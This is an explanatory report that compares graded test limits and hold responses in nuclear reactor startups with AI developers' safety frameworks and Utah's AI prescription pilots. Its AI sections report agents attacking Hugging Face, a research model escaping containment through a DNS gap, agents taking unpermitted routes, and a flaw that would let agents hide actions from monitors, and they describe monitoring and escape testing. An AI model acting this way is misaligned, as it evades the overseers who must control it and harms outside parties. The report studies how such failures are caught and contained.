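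Entergy checked the acoustic model with a blind test. Its contractor, Continuum Dynamics, received measurements from eight points on the steam pipes of a scale model and predicted the pressures on the scale model's dryer without seeing the dryer data. Entergy judged that the results confirmed the method. The NRC still wanted more evidence about the acoustic model's uncertainty, which affected how it wrote the license.

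### A lower limit derived from the upper one

Entergy based the Level 1 limit on a fatigue stress of 13,600 psi, the value in the engineering code for 100 billion cycles of vibration. Level 2 was 80% of that:

0.80 × 13,600 psi = 10,880 psi.

Engineers converted each stress into a limit curve, which gives the highest acceptable strain signal at each frequency of vibration. The plant had reached a limit if any part of the signal from any of the four pipes reached that limit's curve.

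Susquehanna's engineers had worked in the opposite direction for their pressure limits, so a Level 2 failure there meant that the plant had not behaved as predicted. At Vermont Yankee, reaching Level 2 meant that the plant was getting close to Level 1. Entergy had calculated that the maximum vibration stress at the old full power was only about 25% of the fatigue limit. If the stress had doubled, it would have been a serious surprise but would still have been below 80%.

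Whether 80% leaves enough room depends on how quickly the load grows with power. Suppose, as an illustration, that pressure fluctuations grow with the square of the steam's speed. From 80% of the limit, the speed could then rise by a factor of

√(1 / 0.80) ≈ 1.118,

or about 12%, before the load reached Level 1. Steam flow rises roughly in step with power, so this is more than twice the 5% between test plateaus.

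Resonance can make the load grow faster than the square of the steam's speed. Steam passing the mouth of a side pipe sheds eddies at a rate that depends on the steam's speed. If that rate matches the side pipe's natural frequency, the pipe resonates like a bottle when someone blows across the top. Entergy reports that the peak load on the dryers at Dresden, an uprated plant in Illinois, rose from 0.4 psi to just over 0.7 psi, an increase of about 75%. Under the square rule, a 20% increase in speed would add only 44%. The 80% limit was therefore useful mainly with small steps and frequent measurements.

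Entergy also set limits on moisture carryover, the share of liquid water that leaves the reactor with the steam, because a cracked dryer may let more water through. Level 2 was 0.1% and Level 1 was 0.35%. If engineers evaluated a reading above 0.1% and accepted it, a new Level 2 limit replaced the old one, set at 50% above the average of the previous three readings. After three readings of 0.12%, for example, anything above 0.18% would trigger another evaluation.

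### How long Entergy had to reduce power

At Level 2, the 2005 plan required Entergy to promptly stop raising power and not resume until an engineering evaluation had justified it. The plant could stay at the power level it had reached. This requirement was much like a Level 1 hold at Susquehanna.

At Level 1, Entergy had two hours to return to a previously acceptable power level, unless an engineering evaluation supported staying at the current level or going higher. Within 24 hours, staff had to measure the moisture again and evaluate the dryer's condition. If the evaluation did not support continued operation, operators had another 24 hours to shut the reactor down. If it did, later power steps would be half as large, and engineers had 30 days to calculate how much of the dryer's fatigue life the vibration had used.

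A two-hour allowance seems reasonable for a small excess over a fatigue limit. A dryer vibrating at 143 cycles per second, a frequency that later caused trouble at Vermont Yankee, would go through about a million cycles in two hours and take about 22 years to reach 100 billion. But stress far above the limit could crack the metal much sooner, and the allowance did not depend on the size of the excess.

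Entergy also had to reduce power if data were missing. If it could not get valid strain readings from at least three of the four pipes when they were due, it had two hours to return to a power level where it already had data. If staff could not determine the moisture within 24 hours of reaching a 5% plateau, they had another 12 hours to reduce power.

### What the NRC put in the license

The NRC approved the uprate on March 2, 2006, after more than 11,000 hours of technical review, according to its letter to Massachusetts legislators. Ennis (2006) sent Entergy the license amendment, which contained a long condition about the dryer (*Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*).

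Under the condition, Entergy had to read 32 strain gauges every hour while it raised power above the old limit. At 105%, 110% and 115% of the original power, it had to hold for 24 hours, collect data, inspect the plant and send the NRC an evaluation. It could not raise power further until 96 hours after the NRC's project manager had confirmed receiving the evaluation. Each hold point therefore took at least five days.

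Entergy had also promised not to raise power if the NRC staff found a safety concern during their review. This gave the staff more control than NRC inspectors normally have over a startup program, but less than the French regulator had at Flamanville, because Entergy could raise power once the waiting period ended if the staff had raised no concern.

If a strain peak exceeded the limit curve, the condition required Entergy to return to a power level where no peak exceeded it. Unlike the 2005 plan, this rule had no exception for a favorable engineering evaluation. It also set no deadline in hours for the return. The condition did make the actions in the monitoring plan binding, but Entergy revised the plan more than once, so the two-hour limit may have changed.

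One trigger had no numerical limit. Entergy had to monitor either the water level instruments or the vibration sensors on the steam pipes. If resonances in these readings grew along with the strain signal, Entergy had to stop raising power and document that the dryer was sound, even if the strain was still below the curve. This trigger could catch a worrying trend early, but only if people recognized the trend.

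The condition protected the Level 1 criteria more than the Level 2 criteria. Entergy needed the NRC's approval to loosen the Level 1 criteria, the method behind both sets of strain curves, or the limit of about 80 megawatts between plateaus. Entergy could change other parts of the plan under industry guidance, apparently including the Level 2 moisture limit and the time allowed for each response. Not requiring approval to change the deadlines was a weakness, because a deadline can matter as much as the limit that triggers it.

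### Two stops on the way to 120%

Entergy began raising power above the old limit on March 4. The strain signal from one of the four steam pipes reached Level 2 the next day, at 105%. Entergy stopped the ascent and stayed at 105% while it worked on an evaluation, and the NRC staff agreed that this was acceptable (Manoly 2006, *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee*).

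The signal from the same pipe reached Level 2 again at 112.5%, this time because of a resonance at 143 cycles per second. A second *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) covers that stop. The stresses in the table are for the part of the dryer with the least margin, and the measured-power figures add the contributions from sound waves and local eddies.

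| | First stop | Second stop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power, compared with the original limit | 105% | 112.5% |
| Signal reached Level 2 | March 5 | April 6 |
| Entergy finished or submitted its evaluation | March 26 | April 20 |
| NRC staff stated that they did not object | March 31 | April 21 |
| Calculated stress at that power | 2,920 psi | 3,287 psi |
| Projected stress at the new Level 1 curve | 9,866 psi | 9,514 psi |

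On April 25, 52 days after the ascent began, the NRC approved continuing to 120%. The two stops had taken up 41 of those days, although the planned hold at 105% would have taken about five of the 41 anyway.

The calculated stress was far from a Level 1 failure at both stops. It was about 21% of the fatigue limit at 105% and about 24% at 112.5%. The signal could still reach Level 2 because Entergy compared every frequency in every pipe with the curve, and a narrow peak could touch the curve while adding little to the total stress. Making so many comparisons also raised the chance of an unnecessary stop.

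The stops still had some value. The ascent revealed these resonances, which had not appeared in Entergy's 2005 measurements at the old full power. During the first stop, Entergy used a better acoustic model, more precise instruments and a more detailed structural model of the part with the least margin.

Both times, Entergy also raised the limit curve at the frequencies where the signal had reached it. Entergy has a fairly strong defense for this, although it looks like moving a limit to suit the result. The fatigue stress of 13,600 psi stayed the same and only the conversion from strain to stress changed. The license had required Entergy to recalculate the curve if a signal challenged it, and Entergy had to give the NRC its method for updating the curve before the ascent began. At the second stop, engineers increased their allowance for one of the model's uncertainties from 15% to 25%, which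 lowered the curve at most frequencies.

The NRC staff, with help from Argonne National Laboratory, checked Vermont Yankee's new curves against measurements from Quad Cities Unit 2 in Illinois. That unit's original steam dryer had been severely damaged after an uprate, and its replacement was the only dryer in an operating US boiling water reactor with its own sensors. The new Level 1 curves were below the Quad Cities measurements at the high frequencies of most interest. The first revised curve was above the measurements at some low frequencies, which the staff planned to watch closely.

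The projected stresses were also reassuring. Even if the signals in all four pipes rose to the first revised Level 1 curve, the stress would be 9,866 psi. That is 27% below the fatigue limit, not about 40% as Manoly states. For the second curve, the stress would be 30% below the limit.

The weak point was that every stress figure depended on the acoustic model, and the staff had not finished reviewing its uncertainties when they let the ascent continue. Under the license, Entergy had to return the plant to its original power if it did not resolve the uncertainties in the dryer analysis within 90 days of the amendment. Vermont Yankee therefore could not keep the extra power indefinitely with the question unresolved, whereas at Susquehanna an open item could pass from one plateau to the next.

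The monitoring continued after the plant reached full power. Entergy had to inspect the dryer during three refueling outages, starting in spring 2007, and follow the plan for at least one full operating cycle. If an inspection found an unacceptable fatigue crack, the plan would stay in force for another cycle. This was sensible because fatigue damage builds up over time, so a dryer could pass every test during the ascent and crack a year later.

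Strain limits for the dryer could not cover everything that faster steam might damage. At Quad Cities, running at uprated power had significantly degraded relief valves, and the NRC formed a special team to evaluate the utility's response. Vermont Yankee's license also required plant inspections at each hold point, which might reveal some such damage.

TVA's *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2005) describes an uprate plan that set out its limits in less detail. The plan was for Browns Ferry Unit 1, a reactor in Alabama that had been shut down since 1985. TVA, a federally owned utility, planned to raise power in steps of no more than 5% and evaluate routine measurements before each further step. It left the tests' acceptance criteria to plant procedures. It also argued against repeating some of the most severe tests, including closing all the main steam isolation valves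 at high power.

### Acceptance and review criteria at pressurized water reactors

Some pressurized water reactors have two grades called acceptance criteria and review criteria, particularly in tests of the core's physics. An acceptance criterion usually protects an assumption in the safety analysis. A review criterion is a tighter check on a prediction, and missing it leads to an evaluation. This is close to General Electric's original scheme, but the names make it clearer that a result can miss the tighter criterion and still be acceptable.

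*STPEGS UFSAR Chapter 14 Initial Test Program*, which covers the two Westinghouse reactors of the South Texas Project, gives a general definition of acceptance criteria as the standards for judging "the success or failure of the test", without dividing them into grades. Shift managers can refuse or stop a test if conditions could endanger people or equipment or violate the technical specifications, even if no result has missed its criterion.

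The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a newer Westinghouse design, calls for administrative procedures for resolving failures to meet performance criteria and for what the plant needs before it passes a hold point. This general requirement does not assign different responses to different grades of failure.

The AP1000 program varies the amount of testing with experience. Crews run some tests only on the first plant and others only on the first three. For example, the first three plants release steam through valves that would rapidly lower the reactor's pressure in an accident. Later plants can skip this test if their owners justify applying the earlier results. One reason to skip it is that it subjects major components to large temperature changes. Each later plant must still check its own pipes and valves, because the earlier results show only that the design works, and a construction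 fault could affect just one plant.

### Failed commissioning tests in the BWRX-300

GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Preliminary Safety Report (PSR) Chapter 14* (2025) outlines how a future British owner would commission the BWRX-300, the company's current small boiling water reactor. Each test procedure would include acceptance criteria, hold points and "back-out provisions", which are steps for putting the plant in a safe condition if an anticipated risk arises.

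Staff would have to finish reviewing the results of each stage before starting the next. To pass a hold point, they would also need written confirmation that the work due by then was complete and that every system needed for safe operation in the next stage was available. The owner would also need the regulator's consent where the regulator required it.

The BWRX-300 commissioning chapter does not divide acceptance criteria into levels or specify a response when a result misses one. Its back-out provisions cover the immediate danger, and its review lets managers stop the program, but neither determines whether a particular miss should stop it. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's ESBWR plan, by contrast, called for the owner to define categories of criteria and a response for each. The BWRX-300 chapter is an early, high-level document written before the owner's arrangements were known, so graded responses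 may be added later.

### The triggers and responses compared

| Program | Lower trigger | Lower response | Upper trigger | Upper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna startup tests | Result misses expected performance | Investigate; testing may continue | Result misses a Level 1 limit, usually a design value | Hold the plant, resolve the problem and repeat the test |
| ESBWR vibration test | Vibration exceeds the prediction | Investigate; testing may continue | Vibration exceeds a limit based on fatigue stress | Put the plant or affected system in a safe condition and resolve the problem |
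| Vermont Yankee dryer, strain | Signal reaches the curve for 80% of the fatigue limit | Stop raising power until an evaluation justifies going on | Signal reaches the curve for the full fatigue limit | Reduce power, within two hours under the 2005 plan |
| Vermont Yankee dryer, moisture under the 2005 plan | Carryover exceeds 0.1% | Stop raising power until an evaluation justifies going on | Carryover exceeds 0.35% | Reduce power within two hours, unless an evaluation supports staying |
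| Pressurized water reactors with review criteria | Result misses a review criterion | Evaluate the difference | Result misses an acceptance criterion | Treat the test as failed; the plant's procedures set the response |
| BWRX-300 commissioning | None given | None given | Stage review or hold point requirements incomplete | Do not start the next stage |

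## How AI developers respond when a model fails a safety test

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish their rules for handling dangerous ones in documents called safety frameworks. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each have one. The main tool in these frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of some ability, such as hacking, at which a developer must add safeguards or pause.

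A reactor pump fails a test by performing worse than its designers expected, and workers can repair it and test it again. An AI model crosses a capability threshold by doing well on a test. If the model has learned to break into computers, it usually keeps that skill, so a retest has to show that the safeguards around it work.

Developers also test behavior, such as whether a model stays within its instructions. These tests are more like reactor startup tests than capability tests are, because a well-made model should pass, and a developer can retrain one that fails and test it again. Developers' written thresholds mostly concern capability, but misbehavior helped cause all three holds at OpenAI in August and September 2026.

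### OpenAI's two thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

This response is graded, but it has no equivalent of a Level 2 criterion, because High blocks a release and Critical can block development. It is closer to the arrangement at Vermont Yankee, where even the lower limit stopped the rise in power.

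A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Susquehanna's committees and superintendent divided the work similarly, but they usually had a measured value to compare with a limit. OpenAI's leaders have to decide how much protection is enough to satisfy the word "sufficiently".

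OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that covers the company's legal obligations, including those under the European Union's AI Act. Some of its duties depend on legal thresholds for computing power, and its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. A model could therefore trigger duties under one document but not the other, much as Susquehanna's injection pump missed its startup limit but met its license limit.

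### Anthropic's change from fixed levels to risk reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, closely resembled a Level 1 hold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This rule was stricter than Susquehanna's in one respect, because it required action before the limit was reached rather than after.

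In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a substantially different version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework and says one aim of the change was to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix has notes on the old safety levels.

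This layout suggests that an overall judgment of risk now fills much of the role that fixed levels did before. This judgment can account for facts that nobody foresaw when writing a threshold, including how several modest abilities combine. But outsiders have a harder time telling whether a model has failed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different rules for models that could help with cyberattacks, for example. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described a worrying level of cyber ability but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) found that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but under that version no test result requires it to add safeguards. If each company built a model that met OpenAI's High threshold for cyber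 ability, OpenAI would have to withhold its model until the safeguards were ready, while Anthropic could decide case by case.

Anthropic could still choose the stricter response. One control rod test at the Washington plant also had no written criterion, and the engineers judged the results sensibly. The missing threshold makes Anthropic's response harder to predict, but not necessarily weak.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and expected harm

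Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

| Framework | Cyber trigger | What evaluators must establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | What the model can do |
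| OpenAI, Critical | With tools and no human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model adds expected harm at severe scale | How much harm would follow, compared with no generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | None | Nothing that commits Anthropic to a response |

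A test score alone cannot show how much harm a model would add. Anterola and colleagues suggest estimating it separately for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a successful attempt. The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

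Many attacks have several steps that must all succeed, so *P* is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If a better model raises each step to 90%, the figure becomes

0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Each step has improved by only an eighth, but expected harm has risen by about 80%, so small gains on separate tests can hide a large change in risk.

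The estimate also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model available to the public through a programming interface. The factor is lower for restricted access and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model. A factor of 0.2 would reduce the estimated harm to a fifth. This is one way a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

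The inputs are difficult to estimate. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year for worldwide harm from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under California's AI safety law, SB-53, more than $1 billion in damage counts as catastrophic. That figure applies to a single incident and the baseline to a year of worldwide harm, but the uncertainty in the baseline is hundreds of times larger than the legal figure. Anterola and colleagues present their inputs as illustrative.

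Google DeepMind's trigger is thus closer to what people care about, but harder to test than OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues try to connect the two triggers by using capability scores to stand in for terms in the harm estimate. Reactor engineers do something similar when they time an emergency pump instead of causing the accident it is meant to handle. But Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

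A different kind of trigger has been proposed for AI systems that automate AI research. Evaluators would measure the past rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This check resembles a Level 2 criterion because it compares a result with a prediction. A break in the trend would show that developers had misjudged the pace of progress, even if nobody could yet say what harm would follow.

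### Vague limits and optional responses

The three companies' frameworks share weaknesses with those of other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores reflect written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy.

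All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. NRC staff objected to similarly vague wording, such as "function properly", in General Electric's draft criteria for the ABWR.

The responses were vague too. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had earlier found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. A policy can therefore include such conditions and still allow the company to continue development when they are met.

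Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control. If a model reaches a given level of risk, the developer's safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer should pause until they do. This would work like a Level 1 hold with its release condition written in advance. The developer would also need to set the risk limit below the dangerous level, because capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

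The usual defense of vague wording is that nobody knows enough to set fixed limits. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical for this reason. General Electric could draw on dozens of earlier startups when it set criteria for a new reactor, while each new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had. A developer that chose a numerical limit too early could end up measuring the wrong thing.

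This is a good reason not to set every limit in advance, but a weaker reason not to commit to a response. Vermont Yankee's license set no numerical limit on growing resonances but still required a stop. A developer could likewise commit to stopping whenever its evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous ability, without first defining that ability exactly.

SB-53 may discourage firm commitments. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer wording such as "may consider", which leaves the company with fewer commitments to violate.

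### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

A written threshold contributed to OpenAI's first hold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved compromised accounts on four services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece and let some of it resume.

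On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold.

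Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the *Preparedness Framework* had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, so both the criterion and the response were set beforehand. But if the two-week pause had ended by August 18, it began no later than August 4, before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra. The Hugging Face attack probably mattered as well. OpenAI named both the finding and the attack as reasons for its safety work, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack.

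The hold was much like one at a reactor. OpenAI ran smaller training runs and evaluations while the largest run waited, just as Susquehanna's crew tested a smaller pump after the July 1984 blackout. OpenAI first moved safety work and alignment work, which aims to make a model act as people intend, to the more secure systems. Other work stayed paused until it met the new security requirements, so OpenAI could lift the hold in parts.

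The security requirements were fairly concrete and included tighter limits on network access and stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model. The condition for starting the largest run was less clear. OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not say what test result would be enough.

In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The finding required stronger safeguards but did not end the project.

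OpenAI also introduced a rule for individual alarms. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

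Unlike many safety frameworks, this rule specifies in advance what to do when people are unsure. Following it takes extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much as running the monitored models. The rule also assumes that someone can stop the activity quickly.

### The escape on September 20

That assumption proved wrong a month later, on September 20. A research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

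TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-priority alert, the August rule called for a pause about two hours sooner.

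OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models. The escape had violated an existing requirement that the model stay offline. OpenAI had also written in August that it was designing its networks so that a single breach would not give unauthorized access to the internet. But the August alarm rule covered only the activity that set off the alarm, so the wider pause seems to have been a judgment made after the escape.

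The pause was also broader than a typical reactor hold because it stopped evaluations. As a result, OpenAI lost some evidence that could have helped it decide when to resume. Stopping evaluations was probably still the right choice, since an evaluation that gives a model tools can create the same danger as training.

OpenAI required itself to validate its fixes and run more tests in which attackers tried to defeat the safeguards before it resumed training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the escape.

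The retest was demanding because the agents searched for new ways out instead of only trying the old one. But it also exposed new flaws, so the safeguards were still incomplete when it began. The best evidence that the safeguards work would be a second round, after the repairs, in which the agents failed to get out. Susquehanna's injection pump had to pass two cold starts in a row for a similar reason. Reuters does not mention a second round.

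OpenAI did not resume training the model that escaped, and instead planned a new run with more alignment work. It therefore did not have to prove that further training had removed the model's tendency to look for ways to escape. The replacement still needs its own tests because the tendency could reappear.

Later, in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out broader safeguards for containing its models during research, use inside the company and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

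The 35-second limit is precise enough to serve as an acceptance criterion, and OpenAI could check it with regular drills, much as Susquehanna timed its pump. But the time starts when someone gives the order. In September the longest delay came before a person stopped the run, so the automatic stop, which failed, matters more than the 35-second limit.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also announced on September 28 that it would delay the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

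When a persistent agent meets an obstacle, it tries another route, which may be one it has no permission to use. This failure is harder to fix than a slow pump in a nuclear plant, because training that reduces unauthorized behavior could also make the model give up too soon.

Beaumont does not name any test, score or threshold that the model missed. OpenAI may have had a written internal limit, but from outside the decision looks like a case-by-case judgment. Jain also gave no condition for releasing the model. If OpenAI releases a later version, outsiders will be unable to tell whether it met the same standard or a lower one.

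The decision is nevertheless some evidence for relying on judgment. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when it had strong commercial reasons to present a new model. It stopped the release because of how the model behaved, but its published High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks concern what a model is able to do. If OpenAI had followed only those thresholds, it might have released the model.

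Susquehanna's written criteria likewise list only the cases in which testing must stop, and staff can stop it in other cases too. OpenAI could do the same with its alignment tests by publishing a short list of results that would always block a release and leaving its staff free to block one for other reasons.

### Outside review of developers' safeguards

A hold can begin only if someone detects the failure, and outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems conducted earlier that year. According to Reuters, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

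OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. NRC inspectors, by contrast, check that a plant has completed any retest. A review that ends with a list of faults is a useful record, but it leaves the developer to judge its own repairs.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more regular access. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Working inside the company should let assessors see problems while staff are still discussing them, as NRC inspectors can when they attend a plant's review meetings.

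Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, including how to select the reviewers and what access they receive. The review starts from Anthropic's own account of the risk. Reviewers can challenge the reasoning, but they also need enough access to find hazards the company left out.

OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. It argues that every frontier reinforcement learning run should need structured safety documentation before it may proceed. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim because each new level of capability brings complex behavior that is hard to predict.

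Such a requirement would turn the decision to continue a run into a hold point. Its strength would depend on who could refuse to let the run continue. Flamanville's operator also wrote its own safety files, but the regulator decided whether they were good enough.

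## Applying two levels to the autonomy of AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, running programs or moving money. Its autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. Autonomy resembles reactor power more than capability does, because people can raise it in steps and lower it again. For example, a company can cut off an agent's access to the company's bank account in seconds.

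*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A scale like this can define the steps, but a company also has to decide what to do when an agent fails on one of them. Nobody seems to have proposed General Electric's two levels for this purpose, so the invoice agent described below is only an illustration. Utah, however, is already running pilots that raise an AI system's autonomy in steps with real patients.

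### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah under an agreement with the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service is for adults, offers only topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatment plans.

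A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the physician starts as an approver and becomes an observer. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations. If the rate in the pilot is 96%, physicians will disagree with the prescriptions for about 4 of the first 100 patients and about 20 of the 500 in the next stage. They can correct the 4 before the patients receive them, but they will find the 20 afterward. Finding them late is probably acceptable for a skin cream, because most patients who react badly can stop using it.

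Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, have agreements to use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford. Legion's covers psychiatric drugs taken long term, such as antidepressants.

| Pilot | Physician approves each case beforehand | Physician reviews each case afterward | Later checks |
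|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic, original terms | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |

The figures for Legion come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state agency that runs the program. To get through the first 250 requests, Legion can have at most 4 disagreements with physicians. This test is fairly coarse, since a system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. The review of the next 1,000 requests is much stricter, and a system with a 3% rate would almost certainly fail it.

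An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Legion's AI must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. If it missed suicidal thoughts in one of 250 patients and made no other mistakes, its agreement rate would be 99.6%, which is above the requirement. The office's summary doesn't specify a separate response to a missed handover. Under a Level 1 criterion, one such failure would be enough to stop the AI from renewing prescriptions unsupervised.

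### What Utah does when an AI system falls short

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI tool in a clinical pilot ordinarily has to meet a numerical benchmark for agreement with the clinicians checking it before they move to lighter monitoring. Missing a benchmark "stops the advance," but the tool can stay at its current stage, much as Vermont Yankee could stay at its current power after reaching the lower vibration limit. A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them.

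The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Any change to the proposal needs the signatures of the company, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Nolla therefore cannot loosen the protocol alone, but the state apparently also needs Nolla's signature to tighten it. At Susquehanna, however, the utility could make a test stricter without asking anyone. Utah still has a strong bargaining position, because the office can end any of these agreements at any time.

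The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a more specific clause. If Doctronic fails to meet its general obligations, which include following its safety protocol, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement becomes void, and the state can enforce its licensing rules again. The clause does not require Doctronic to stop renewing prescriptions while it prepares the plan, and it does not provide for a return to physician approval of each case, which would be the natural hold condition. The office could negotiate that return, but a written rule would be faster in an emergency.

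Utah has since changed two parts of the Doctronic pilot. Under the original terms, Doctronic could move to review after the fact once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. That averages about 1.3 prescriptions for each of the 192 drugs on the list, so physicians might never have checked how the AI handled some of them. Now each group of medications moves separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, so the evidence for each move comes from the group it applies to. Each move still requires the office's approval.

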